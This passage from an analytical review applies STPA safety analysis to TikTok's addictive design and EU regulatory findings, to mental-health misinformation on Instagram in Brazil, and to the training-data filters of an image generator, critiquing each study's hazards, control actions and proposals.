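| Unsafe control action | Constraint | Recommendation to the government |
|---|---|---|
| The application lets users bypass screen-time alarms and carry on (UCA 8) | It must not let them bypass the alarms | Require strict enforcement of screen-time tools |
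| The application does not introduce screen-time tools to users who are unaware of them (UCA 14) | It must introduce the tools to these users | Raise awareness of the tools through education |
| The application shows users messages reminding them to keep up their streaks (UCA 7) | It must not nudge them to maintain streaks daily | Regulate features that promote daily use, and educate users about them |
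| The development team relies on engagement metrics to choose and weight the data for the recommenders (UCA 16) | It must not rely on these metrics alone | Use metrics of user wellness |

In Tran's loss scenarios, TikTok deliberately keeps its screen-time tools weak. It places them deep in the settings and lets users dismiss the alarms because strict enforcement would reduce engagement. Tran adds that the company knows the tools are largely ineffective and keeps them mainly to show policymakers that it is doing something. The interviews support the claim that people overlook or bypass the tools, but they provide no evidence about the company's motives, for which Tran relies on published work.

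The constraint on bypassing alarms is problematic because it protects autonomy by taking away a choice. If the student could not override the one-hour limit she set herself, the application would be enforcing her earlier decision. She might be grateful, but she might also have a good reason to continue that evening. A limit set by the state would be harder to justify for an adult, and Tran acknowledges that many people would see such rules as authoritarian. One compromise would be to let users decide in advance whether they can override their limits.

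The loss scenario for streaks depends on social pressure. TikTok reminds a user about her streak, she worries about disappointing her friend, and she opens the app to send something. In a companion UCA, the application does not let users resume a streak after a missed day, and the corresponding constraint requires that it do so. But the students told Tran that TikTok had recently introduced such a feature and that it was a relief. STPA can still list the UCA, but the thesis should have made clear that the company had already met much of the constraint. Recovery may also prolong streaks, and with them the obligation to send something every day.

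Tran treats reliance on engagement metrics as the root cause of the UCAs that concern features. These features keep people on the app, which improves the metrics. The development team then uses the metrics to choose the next features and justify its decisions to senior managers, who care about engagement because TikTok earns money from advertising and online shopping. Fixing one feature may therefore achieve little, because a team with the same goal can build another like it.

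The controllers in Tran's table of UCAs are the application, the recommenders, the development team and the users. The table has no UCA for senior managers, who appear in the loss scenario, or for the government, which receives the recommendations. This leaves a gap between the UCAs and policy. A UCA for the ministry could have been "the ministry approves a social network without requiring data on compulsive use". That would have led more directly to Tran's proposals to add unreflective habits to legislation and to base policy on research into the harms.

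Some of the UCAs also make little use of context, which is supposed to separate safe control actions from unsafe ones. In one, the application sends notifications while people are using TikTok, and in another it sends them while people are not using TikTok, so together they cover all times. Tran's explanation is that most of TikTok's features are inherently hazardous, unlike the brakes of an aircraft, whose purpose is safety. If so, the analyst is objecting to the feature itself and does not need a table of contexts to do so. The constraints are narrower, as they prohibit only "non-essential" notifications.

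### When the product works as designed

Leveson and Thomas sort the causes of a loss into four groups: unsafe behaviour by the controller, inadequate feedback, problems on the path between the controller and the process, and problems in the process itself. Tran used only the first group because the other three seemed to be mainly about malfunctioning physical parts, whereas TikTok's features work as intended and the company quickly repairs the ones that break.

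The observation about deliberate design matters because better information may not help when the design is deliberate. It will probably improve the decisions of the foreman on the roof, who wants his crew to be safe, but a development team whose goal is engagement may already know that people stay longer than they intend and regard this as success. If so, the problem is the goal, as with Facebook's ranking metric, and the control structure helps to identify who could change it.

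But Tran was probably too quick to dismiss the other groups of causes. Feedback can be inadequate even when every sensor works, as when nobody tells the foreman about a missing rail. TikTok's team may lack any measure of whether people wanted to spend the evening on the app, and the recommendation to use wellness metrics is a proposal to supply one. A control action can also fail on its way to the process even when no equipment is faulty. For example, a user can correctly press "not interested" and see no change because the recommender gives the button little weight.

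Tran found slow harms hard to conceptualise and thought some causal categories seemed irrelevant, but also found that the control structure gave a systematic overview and that the UCAs, constraints and loss scenarios led to detailed recommendations. This assessment seems fair, though the thesis does not compare STPA with another method, and the interviews had already revealed the problems with screen-time alarms and streaks. Most of what STPA added was an account of who could fix these problems.

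### The European Commission as a controller

European regulators have now examined much of the same design. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services (Article 34) and take effective measures against them (Article 35). In STPA terms, the European Commission is a controller above the company. Its control actions include demands for information, binding commitments and fines, and the feedback it receives includes the company's own risk assessments.

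The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and, on 6 February 2026, announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design breached the act. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as the features at issue. Streaks do not appear in the Commission's summary. The Commission believes that constant rewards put users into "autopilot mode", which is close to Tran's account of habit. It also found that people can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, which corresponds to UCA 8. Its proposed remedies include effective screen-time breaks and disabling infinite scroll over time. Tran similarly asks for cues to stop after a long session.

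The Commission had access to TikTok's internal data and documents, which Tran lacked, and it reached a similar conclusion about the screen-time tools. This agreement makes Tran's reconstruction more credible. It does not validate STPA, because neither the method nor the thesis appears in the Commission's announcement, and both inquiries drew on research into compulsive behaviour.

The Commission also took a more practical approach to slow harm, criticising TikTok for disregarding indicators of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. These indicators do not show when a habit becomes harmful, but a company can track them and a regulator can ask for them. That threshold also matters less under the act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce risks before anyone has proved a loss. A spokesman said at the European Commission's *Midday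 press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026) that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok, but such figures cannot be applied directly to university students in Hue.

A further preliminary finding, on 6 November 2026, concerned the recommender itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the feed creates "rabbit holes" by recommending more of whatever a person interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Tran's third loss also involves a feed that narrows around one theme, but Tran is concerned with the range of people a student might want to become, while the Commission is concerned with mental health.

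According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), the Commission thinks that the "not interested" button may fail to change the feed because the algorithm gives priority to watch time over the user's stated choice. Tran set aside loss scenarios of this kind, in which a user takes the right action but it has too little effect. The priority given to watch time may also explain why the students in Hue found that they could change their feeds by skipping videos, since skipping reduces watch time. Tran considered even this effect temporary, because the feed soon adapts to whatever the user watches next.

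The Commission's suggested changes include giving more weight to preferences users state explicitly, no longer using watch time as a recommendation signal, and testing the algorithm regularly. These are more specific than Tran's constraint that the team must not rely on engagement metrics alone. The Commission seems right to concentrate on the design of the main feed. The act already requires platforms to offer a feed without personalisation, but Infobae reports that a Commission official told Politico only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. An optional safeguard provides little protection if hardly anyone uses it, as Tran also concluded about the screen-time tools.

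None of these findings is final. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), and it also rejected the November findings. The company may inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission has to consult the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission could then issue a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026). The European Commission's register of enforcement actions, which runs to 6 November 2026 for TikTok, lists neither such a decision nor a fine. The same register records fines of €120 million for X and €200 million for the online shop Temu.

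A regulator of feeds runs a serious risk of acting too late. More than two and a half years after the proceedings began, the Commission had still not ordered TikTok to change its design. Part of the delay protects the company's right to defend itself. But a platform can alter its recommender much faster than the Commission can complete a case, so a final decision could describe a product that has already changed. The Commission suggests regular tests of the algorithm, which would help if the regulator received the results.

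Tran recommended that Vietnam regulate all social media platforms in the same way, because they copy one another's features and would otherwise reproduce the harmful ones elsewhere. In Europe, the duties to assess and reduce risks apply to every very large platform, but the Commission has to make its case against each company separately. A separate Commission investigation has provisionally found that Instagram and Facebook pose excessive risks of addiction, partly because of personalised recommendations and autoplay, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Meta, which owns both services, disputes this.

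## Mental-health misinformation on Instagram: a system analysis with young adults in Brazil

*Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram* (Zanon Brenck, 2025) combines STPA with interviews about people's values and proposes four changes to the app. Like Tran's thesis on TikTok, it is a master's thesis supervised by Roel Dobbe and Lavinia Marin. Zanon Brenck defended it at Delft on 16 June 2025 after about five months' work. The thesis defines misinformation as claims about mental health that current science does not support, whatever the intention behind them. It focuses on Brazil, where Instagram has about 134 million users and where cost, stigma and long waits keep many people from getting care.

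Zanon Brenck first worked through all four steps of STPA using published research. This produced one loss, three hazards, 28 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and two loss scenarios. After interviewing ten people, Zanon Brenck revised one hazard and its constraint, wrote four new UCAs for that hazard and added the proposed changes to the control structure. According to the methods chapter, the loss scenarios would also be revised, but the thesis contains no revised scenarios, so the second pass lacks the fourth step. The thesis also does not apply STAMP to a past accident. It mentions the suicide of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had engaged with roughly 2,100 posts about depression, self-harm or suicide in six months, only to explain why the subject matters.

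Value-sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman developed, is a way of designing technology around the values of the people it affects. Designers identify these people and what they probably value, ask them about those values, and then examine how particular features help or harm them. A value such as autonomy is too abstract to program, so designers translate it into norms, such as that users must be able to control what they see, and then into features. *Translating the value of well-being into design features of social media platforms* (Figueroa, de Reuver, Marin and colleagues, 2026) does this for well-being.

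STPA and VSD should fit together well, because an STPA analyst can easily end up guessing what stakeholders value instead of asking them, and VSD provides a way to ask.

### One loss and three hazards

In the conceptual phase, the first of three, Zanon Brenck listed 14 groups of stakeholders and drew diagrams of six self-reinforcing loops. In one loop, a person believes a false claim, treats herself wrongly, feels worse and becomes more receptive to the next false claim. Zanon Brenck found possible harms in the literature to individuals, such as delayed treatment, and to society, such as distrust of doctors, but kept a single loss, a decline in users' mental well-being after repeated exposure to misleading or distressing content. Focusing on one loss allowed a deeper analysis, and Zanon Brenck assumed that individual losses would add up to social ones.

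The hazards, slightly shortened, are:

- H-1: People act on unverified information without professional advice, and diagnose or treat themselves wrongly.
- H-2: The recommender gives priority to engaging content regardless of its accuracy.
- H-3: Financial incentives undermine moderation, so harmful misinformation stays online.

H-3 names a cause, which a hazard should not do. Its only loss scenario is about a filter that cannot recognise new slang, not about money.

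### Moderation and user reports

The main control structure covers users, two algorithms, and the developers, moderators and managers at Instagram. A new post first goes to a moderation algorithm, which blocks it or lets it through. An engagement algorithm then selects which users see it. Moderators apply the company's policies and review uncertain cases, developers turn the policies into code, and managers set targets.

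In the loss scenario about moderation, the filter looks for keywords and for patterns from posts that Instagram has already flagged. People who post misinformation get past it with euphemisms, emojis and unusual spellings. The filter also receives no timely updates from mental-health experts or fact-checkers, so its process model becomes outdated. This is the clearest feedback gap in the thesis. An obvious remedy is to give the experts a channel to the developers, but none of the four final proposals includes one.

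A user's report is both a control action and feedback, since it asks Instagram to act on a post and also tells the moderators that the post exists. Zanon Brenck lists four UCAs for reporting:

- The tools are unavailable when a user meets misinformation.
- Users report valid content.
- The button appears only after a user has finished watching.
- The function disappears too soon or does not work for some accounts.

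In a related UCA, the recommender keeps suggesting harmful content after users have reported it. These UCAs are possibilities prompted by the STPA categories. The thesis gives no evidence that Instagram's reporting tools have these faults, and no loss scenario for any of them.

A simpler problem is that people may not report posts at all. In the interviews, one student said he had never been angry enough to report a post, and instead pressed "not interested" and scrolled on. That button adjusts his own feed, whereas a report could protect other people. A doctor used to send friends absurd posts to criticise, but was trying to stop because sharing increased the posts' engagement. Someone who believes a false cure works has no reason to report it. Instagram therefore gets little feedback from the users most at risk, much as YouTube did when it waited for someone to flag disturbing children's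 videos.

A second diagram adds Brazilian institutions, including the health ministry, the health regulator and the data protection authority. Zanon Brenck found no direct line of control or feedback between Instagram and the public health bodies. Under a 2014 law, platforms had to remove posts when a court ordered it but were not otherwise responsible for what users posted. A bill against false information had not passed by February 2025. So the health ministry could see patients arrive late or with the wrong treatment and have no formal way to make Instagram respond. Zanon Brenck leaves regulation to future research.

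### What ten people counted as harm

In the second, empirical phase, Zanon Brenck conducted interviews in Portuguese with five women and five men aged 20 to 33, including a doctor, a lawyer and a schoolteacher. Each discussed two invented characters based on the loss scenarios. Ana, an anxious student, keeps seeing videos that claim fasting and lemon water cure anxiety. She tries them instead of seeking help, and gets worse. Gabriel, who struggles to concentrate, sees many videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), begins to suspect he has it and tries some of the routines they recommend.

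Zanon Brenck grouped the participants' concerns under the values of knowledge, autonomy, safety and integrity, which often conflicted. Participants wanted accurate information but also quick answers, and they liked that the information was free but found it too general. They thought people should be free to explore, but worried that some would adopt a diagnosis that did not fit. One participant described a friend who was convinced he had ADHD and was furious when a psychologist attributed his problems to stress.

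Most participants thought Ana's case was worse. Fasting could damage her health, and several thought her anxiety could turn into depression. Gabriel might find a useful habit, such as working in short timed sessions. H-1 covers both cases equally, because both characters act without professional advice. Many participants thought it was acceptable to try something from Instagram if it was harmless and did not replace a doctor. The doctor added that many Brazilians cannot afford a psychologist or psychiatrist, which makes even imperfect free information more valuable.

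This comparison is flawed because Ana's condition worsens in her story, while Gabriel's story doesn't include how he fares. One participant cited this difference when explaining his answer. Zanon Brenck also observed that people took physical harm more seriously, perhaps because they can see it. Perceived risk therefore may not be a reliable guide to which hazard matters most, particularly when the loss is a gradual decline in mental well-being.

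The interviews affected the choice of hazard and the remedies but did not change the loss, although VSD could also have been a source of losses. For example, an analyst could derive the loss "users lose access to helpful information about mental health" from the value of knowledge. Three of the 28 UCAs already concern this loss, because in them Instagram flags or filters legitimate content. The thesis links them to H-3, but removing a good post cannot cause a bad one to stay online. These UCAs need their own hazard, which an analyst could have derived from the participants' values.

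Zanon Brenck carried only H-2 into the second analysis, because participants had spoken consistently and in detail about being trapped in a "bubble". One man said that over several years his feed had become so dark that friends asked him to stop sending them posts from it. Zanon Brenck concluded that participants rarely mentioned moderation, but this is less clear from the interview extracts. One woman asked what the platform was doing about moderation, another said that Instagram had no policy on fake news, and a teacher wanted it filtered but did not know how. The student who never reported posts distrusted community notes, in which users add corrections, because the majority is not always right. These comments probably justified keeping H-3, and dropping it meant that the problems with reporting were not analysed further.

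### From Ana's feed to a remedy

Ana's case shows how the method leads from a cause to an intervention. Instagram sets its recommender to maximise likes, shares and watch time. The flaw in the process model is the assumption that engaging posts are good ones, because the recommender cannot distinguish a verified treatment from a popular false cure. After Ana watches one recommended video about fasting, the recommender shows her more. She comes to believe the claim, delays getting help and becomes more anxious, which is the loss.

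The original constraint on H-2 barred the recommender from promoting content unless reliable health sources had verified it. That would have kept the fasting videos out of Ana's recommendations, but also excluded many of the personal stories that participants found helpful. In the third, technical phase, Zanon Brenck reworded the hazard as the recommender reinforcing personalised echo chambers. The new constraint requires the recommender to introduce contrasting or diverse content from time to time. The new UCAs are failing to introduce such content, choosing content that is too similar, starting too late and stopping too soon.

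The remedy came from a participant who studies physical education. He suggested that if, say, 80% of what someone watches is about anxiety, one Reel (a short video) in five should come from an organisation competent to discuss it. Zanon Brenck turned this into an "echo chamber breaker", a second algorithm that detects repetitive viewing and signals the recommender to insert posts from verified health institutions. The thesis does not define how much repetition is too much, or when an intervention would be "too late" or "too soon".

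Ana might also not believe the new posts. One participant said that a person this deep in a belief would dismiss even a relative or a professional. Zanon Brenck acknowledges the point and cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguishes a bubble, where other views are absent, from an echo chamber, where people have learned to distrust them. More information can help in a bubble, but in an echo chamber someone first has to rebuild trust. The recommender could therefore take the correct action and have no effect on Ana. New loss scenarios could have covered this failure.

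The breaker also does not change the recommender's original goal. Zanon Brenck cites a study by Fernández and colleagues which found that algorithms biased towards popular items tend to amplify misinformation, and that other algorithms can reduce its spread. Changing the recommender would address the cause more directly, though a company that earns money from engagement would probably resist it more.

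### Four proposals

Zanon Brenck developed all four proposals from remarks in the interviews. The table sets out the remark behind each proposal and its main weakness.

| Proposal | Remark behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An echo chamber breaker inserts posts from verified institutions | A fixed share of Reels should come from competent organisations | People in an echo chamber may distrust these posts |
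| Posts about mental health carry a trigger warning and advice to seek professional help | Films and soap operas now take more care and warn viewers | Some users cannot afford the recommended help |
| Trusted health institutions get a verification badge | Instagram's badges identify celebrities but not reliable health sources | Individual doctors do not get one |
| Users can choose to see only validated health content | Participants liked having some control over their feeds | A user who trusts false advice has little reason to turn the filter on |

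The table does not show which proposals participants preferred. Zanon Brenck asked them an open question about what could prevent such situations, but the thesis does not report that they compared the finished proposals. Some participants wanted measures that are not on the list, such as penalties for harmful content or government regulation. Many thought public institutions should act, but lack of trust in government was a recurring concern. That lack of trust could weaken the breaker and the badges if the verified institution is the health ministry.

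Zanon Brenck suggests that the filter could switch itself off after a set time to protect Instagram's business interests, and the user would then have to reactivate it. But the automatic cut-off could cause the recommender to stop introducing diverse content too soon, which is the UCA that the filter prevents, according to the thesis. The filter is also optional, so it may attract as few users as TikTok's non-personalised feed.

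Verifying only institutions is easier to defend, because some Brazilian health professionals spread misinformation. But it would do little to help the doctor in the interviews, whose social media advisers told her that her credentials would not interest people and so would not reach many of them. A badge for qualified individuals might have helped her, but someone would then have to check what badge holders post.

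### Limits of the study

Zanon Brenck acknowledges most of the study's limits. The participants were mainly well-educated people from south-eastern Brazil, recruited through Zanon Brenck's personal contacts and then through the participants' own contacts. They reacted to fictional cases and may behave differently in real life. One researcher coded all the interviews. No moderator, platform developer or policymaker took part, so the account of moderation depends on published sources. VSD offers no systematic way to decide which value should prevail when two conflict. Zanon Brenck says no established framework exists for combining VSD with STPA and describes this attempt as exploratory.

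Nobody has tested the proposals. Zanon Brenck recommends experiments, such as comparing engagement and emotional responses between users with an ordinary feed and users with a more varied one. Ana could watch every post the breaker inserts and keep fasting, so it would also be worth measuring whether people believe those posts and whether they then seek help.

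## Filtering the training data of an image generator

*Beyond the ML Model* starts with the pictures and captions used to train an image generator, whereas the studies of feeds all start with a recommender that people already use. Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon of McGill University wrote the paper with Renee Shelby, Andrew Smart, Renelito Delos Santos and Negar Rostamzadeh of Google Research, and they presented it in 2023 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

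Rismani and co-authors wanted to know whether STPA and FMEA could reveal social and ethical risks if the analysts left both methods unchanged and knew little about the model. They chose three stages in an image generator's life, which they call scopes: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and a filmmaker's use of that product. They did one FMEA and one STPA for each scope. Rismani led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented on successive versions.

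### Artists, developers and analysts

Engineers who do a hazard analysis usually work for the company and know the system well. The researchers had to collect that knowledge first, so they held workshops with 15 artists from six countries, including filmmakers, curators and digital artists. All had worked professionally for at least a year and had already used an image generator in their work. In the first of three sessions, the artists described their creative process and the values they cared about most. In the second, a researcher presented the taxonomy of sociotechnical harms by Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, and the artists discussed which of those harms might arise in their own work. The third was about how to improve the generators.

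The study also included hour-long interviews with eight people. They were researchers who had developed or evaluated image generators, software engineers who had built parts of a public demo, and managers who had coordinated the release of one. The interviewer asked them not to share anything confidential, which limits what the interviews could reveal about how these teams work in practice.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Four of the six authors had done FMEA and STPA before, in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. Rismani and colleagues call the results a proof of concept rather than a full analysis. They published no loss scenarios for the training data, so that part of the published analysis lacks the fourth step of STPA.

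Ten to 12 hours, excluding workshops and interviews, is a modest amount of time for analysing one stage of a product. Yet Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that practitioners seldom try to anticipate hazards before they occur.

### Six losses and three hazards

Rismani and colleagues asked about values first and derived their losses from the answers, unlike Zanon Brenck in the Instagram study. They used the same six losses for all three scopes. They list the values and losses separately, but the table pairs them.

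| Loss | What the artists valued | What the developers and evaluators valued |
|---|---|---|
| L1: creativity | Fostering creativity | |
| L2: diversity | Serving a diverse audience | Serving a diverse audience of users |
| L3: accessibility | Artistic media that are open to a diverse group of artists | |
| L4: efficiency | An efficient creative process | Efficient systems |
| L5: quality | | Appropriate, good-quality images that fit the text |
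| L6: reputation | The artist's reputation and identity | The public reputation of the team and the company |

Loss L6 covers both the company's reputation and the artist's, which can conflict. A company can protect its reputation by blocking anything that might cause a scandal, but a painter known for nudes could then find the product useless. Splitting L6 into two losses would have shown that one filter can protect the company while harming the artist.

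The six losses also don't cover the threat to artists' livelihoods or the use of their work as training data without their consent, although the paper's background section mentions both. The study's design made this omission likely. The organisers invited only artists who already used image generators, and the first scope begins once someone has identified the source data, so it excludes how anyone obtained the pictures.

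The goal of the system in the first scope is to produce a training dataset. The three hazards are therefore undesirable states of that dataset, each with the losses it can lead to:

- H1: The dataset contains low-quality pairs of text and image (L1, L4, L5, L6).
- H2: The dataset contains harmful content (L3, L5, L6).
- H3: The dataset is not diverse in representation (L2, L3, L4, L6).

The taxonomy in the second workshop session includes stereotyping as a representational harm, but this analysis treats it through the hazards, not as a separate loss. Shelby and colleagues explain that stereotyping often reflects repeated over- and under-representation. If nearly every picture captioned "nurse" shows a woman, the dataset is not diverse in representation (H3). Pictures or captions that demean a group would count as harmful content (H2).

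This arrangement lets an analyst find the causes of stereotyping, but it changes the reason for preventing it. The losses linked to H3 (diversity, accessibility, efficiency and reputation) fall mostly on the people who make or use the product. A male nurse who never uses an image generator does not clearly suffer any of them when it depicts his profession as female. STPA would have allowed a seventh loss that included him, such as "people lose a fair depiction of their group". Without it, a company could decide to tolerate a stereotype as long as its users don't complain.

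H3 also does not specify what the dataset should represent. The target could be the world's population, the pictures on the internet or the company's customers, and the same dataset might represent one of these but not the others.

### Six filters

Companies publish little about how they prepare training data, so the analysts took the steps from a public data card for Parti, an image generator from Google. A data card is a short document that describes a dataset, in this case FIT400M. According to *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), which introduced Parti, FIT400M is a filtered subset of 1.8 billion examples and one of three datasets used to train the model.

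The steps are:

1. Remove records that contain sensitive data.
2. Remove data that is not in English.
3. Remove images with adult content.
4. Remove text associated with adult content.
5. Remove pairs in which the text does not match the image.
6. Remove text that consists mostly of numbers.

A photograph of a dog with the caption "a brown dog asleep on a sofa" should pass all six filters. If its caption were "20220614 0031", the sixth should remove it.

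The list is a few years old, but newer generators use similar filters. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages, which remove duplicates, sexual and violent images, and unusable captions, among other things. The filters often discard most of what they receive. *Mage-Flow* (2026) started with about 10 billion pairs and kept about 1.3 billion. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues present an open dataset in *MONET* (2026). Their post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, describes a reduction from 2.9 billion web addresses to 104.9 million images. At this scale, even a small bias in the filters could affect a lot of data.

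### Who controls the filters

According to the interviews, software engineers prepare the training data, lawyers advise on privacy and intellectual property, and a responsible ML (machine learning) team sets guidelines for what the data should and should not include.

The control structure has three controllers. At the top, the responsible ML team sets requirements for filtering and for the properties of the finished dataset. The product team, which develops the models, designs new filters and selects their thresholds, the confidence levels at which they remove something. The third controller is automated and does the filtering. The diagram omits lawyers because the analysts assumed that the responsible ML team would identify both legal and ethical requirements. The analysis therefore cannot produce an unsafe control action (UCA) such as "the lawyers approve a dataset without checking the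 rights to its images".

The diagram contains six control actions, and the analysts examined the four just described. They left out the other two because these concern collecting source data, not processing it. Parti's history shows why this omission matters. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) quotes Parti's developers as saying that they had heavily filtered their main training data to keep out sexual and similar images. They then added LAION-400M, a public dataset, at a later stage of training. This improved the model's performance but also led it to generate such images in some contexts. Even perfect filters on the main data would not have prevented this, because the problem came from the choice of an additional source.

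The analysts derived 22 UCAs from the four control actions but published only two of them for this scope. A table in the supplement is captioned as the full list for data processing, but it contains UCAs from the second scope, so outsiders cannot check most of the list. STPA requires every UCA to be linked to at least one hazard, so the fact that all 22 were is little evidence for the analysts' view that the method brings out connections between performance risks and social ones. Some UCAs led to H1 as well as H2 and H3, which is more informative because it shows that the same mistake can harm both the quality of the pictures and the people who use them.

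In one of the two published UCAs, which concerns the second filter, the product team designs a filter for non-English data that removes much of the data and leaves a small dataset. The analysts linked this UCA to H1, low-quality pairs, but not to H3, a lack of diversity. H3 seems to fit better than H1. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares a model trained on about a billion pairs with one trained on a filtered subset a quarter of that size. The model trained on the subset produced slightly more attractive images, with an average aesthetic score of 5.20 instead of 5.07, and matched its prompts about as well. However, the filters had also removed a great deal of "long-tail" data (rare subjects), so heavy filtering reduced variety but not quality. The experiment used general filters for noisy data rather than a language filter, and more data still gave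 the best results, but it is a good reason to mark H3 as true.

### A filter that deletes new English words

The first of the paper's two main findings for this scope also concerns the language filter, which may delete English words that are new or that only particular social groups use. To see how this mistake could lead to a loss, suppose that young women in one city coin a name for a way of tying a headscarf and post photographs with short captions that contain the name and other local slang.

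The filter estimates how likely each caption is to be English. It was built for standard English, so it gives these captions a low score and removes them together with their photographs. As a result, the model is never trained on the name paired with a picture of the scarf. When an artist from the same city types the name into the finished product, she gets pictures of something else. She can try several times to describe the scarf in standard English, or give up.

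In the five-part form that STPA requires, the UCA might read: "The product team provides a filter for non-English data that removes English captions containing new or group-specific words [H3]." H3 leads to the loss of diversity, accessibility, efficiency and reputation. Efficiency is lost because the artist has to do extra work for a result that others get immediately. Shelby and colleagues call this "increased labor" and class it as a quality-of-service harm. Their category of alienation includes the feeling that a product was not made for people like oneself. Rismani and colleagues predict that this filter could alienate artists from some groups. They reason that the mistake would affect people unequally because new words often come from historically marginalised groups.

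The published analysis stops there, but a loss scenario is easy to supply. The product team's process model could include the belief that the filter removes only captions that are not in English. The team's only feedback might be the number of pairs removed, and a few million would not look suspicious in a dataset of this size. A suitable requirement would be for the team to read a sample of the removed captions before training and to test the filter on several varieties of English. The team could also raise the confidence threshold for removing a caption, but more captions in other languages would then get through.

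This chain works only under certain conditions. A language filter generally judges a whole caption, so a long and otherwise ordinary caption with one new word would probably pass. Short captions full of slang are at greater risk. The filter also makes no difference to words coined after the company collected its data, because the model could not have learned them anyway.

A simple remedy is to add material on rare subjects. *Mage-Flow* reports doing this after filtering and states that the additional data went through the same filters and quality checks as the rest. If one of those filters wrongly rejected captions in a group's English, it would reject the added ones too, so the team would have to repair the filter first.

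The analysis also assumes that the purpose of the language filter is sound. Even a filter that works perfectly removes every caption in Hindi, Arabic or Portuguese, along with many pictures of the places where people speak those languages. This seems a more serious threat to diversity than the loss of some slang. Neither of the two published UCAs covers this case, but STPA can, since an action can be unsafe even when the controller carries it out as intended. The missing UCA could be "the product team provides an English-only filter for a product with users around the world [H3]".

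### Requirements that arrive too late

In the second finding, the responsible ML team gives the product team its filtering requirements too late. The product team can't build in the filter until it has those requirements, so the problem can occur even if the filter is flawless and nobody makes a technical mistake.

In another invented case, the responsible ML team decides that the dataset must not contain photographs of identifiable patients in hospitals, and sends this requirement to the product team in June. The product team finished filtering in April and has been training the model since May, so to comply it would have to filter the data again and restart an expensive training run. The product team decides to carry on and deal with the problem in the next version. The dataset still contains the photographs (H2), and the model might later reproduce something close to a real patient's picture.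 The company could lose its reputation (L6), and the patient would lose her privacy, another loss missing from the list.

Several loss scenarios could explain the delay. First, the responsible ML team might have believed that training would start in July because the product team brought the date forward without telling anyone. That is a wrong process model caused by missing feedback. Second, the lawyers might have taken until June to answer a question about privacy. This scenario is hard to see if the diagram leaves out the lawyers. Third, managers might have rewarded the product team for an early launch, so that it had no reason to wait. A shared schedule would address the first scenario. The third requires a rule that training cannot begin until the responsible ML team has approved the filters, and a manager who will enforce it.

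The published wording of this UCA is vague. Its type is "too late", and its context, that the requirements arrive "too late in the process", repeats the type without describing the state of the system. "After the product team has started training" would give the teams a specific deadline. The UCA is also marked as leading to all three hazards, which is true only of requirements in general. A late rule about patients leads to H2, whereas a late rule about blurred pictures leads to H1. A more specific UCA would link to fewer hazards but be easier to act on.

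Even so, the control structure is good for producing this kind of result. For the arrow between the two teams, the analyst has to ask what happens if the requirement is missing, wrong, late or early. A test of the finished model might show that it reproduces pictures of patients, but it wouldn't show that the rule against them arrived a month after training began.

### What FMEA found

For the FMEA, the analysts treated the six filters as steps in a process and asked how each could go wrong. They found three to five failure modes for each filter and 22 in total, the same number as the UCAs.

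| Type of failure | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The filter does too little | 6 | It misses some sensitive data |
| The filter does too much | 6 | It removes English text along with other languages |
| The filter does not work at all | 6 | Pairs whose text does not match the image stay in the dataset |
| The filter does something unintended | 4 | It fails to recognise more modern English words |

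Rismani and colleagues judged that 12 of the 22 had clear social or ethical implications. The other 10 concerned the quality of the images or how well they matched the text.

The published scores cover three failures of the filter for sensitive data. A filter that catches only some of this data has a Risk Priority Number of 315, and one that also removes harmless data has 112. The analysts gave a missing filter the maximum severity of 10, but its Risk Priority Number is only 80 because the developers would probably notice the problem before training, which gives it a detection score of 2. This ranking is sensible if the aim is to find problems that go unnoticed, but it depends heavily on one analyst's guess about what the developers would check.

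FMEA found the problem with new English words because it is a failure of one of the listed filters. It missed the late requirements because a message from one team to another was not one of the steps. It came fairly close, however, as the analysts recorded the lack of a requirement to remove sensitive data as the cause of the missing filter. They did not ask who should have set that requirement, or when.

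This difference between the methods depends partly on how the analysts set up the FMEA. If they had added "the responsible ML team sends its requirements" as a first step, they could hardly have overlooked a possible delay. STPA has the advantage that its diagram includes such messages from the start, whereas an FMEA analyst has to think of adding them. But the same person led both analyses of the same material, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. A comparison between separate teams would be more convincing.

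### How new the findings are

Rismani and colleagues looked for issues that the literature and the media had not yet reported, but they do not describe a systematic search. They call the effect of English-word filters on lexical change novel "to the best of our knowledge". Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that such failures had received little public discussion in connection with image generators.

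The cautious version is easier to defend because researchers had documented the underlying fault years before. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) tested three language-identification systems on tweets. The more closely tweets resembled African-American English, the more often all three systems classified them as non-English. The researchers then read 50 of the tweets each system had rejected and found that most were English. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) pointed out that an analyst might discard all non-English messages before doing anything else, as the second filter does with captions. The problem had become familiar enough to appear in a survey of research on bias, *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020).

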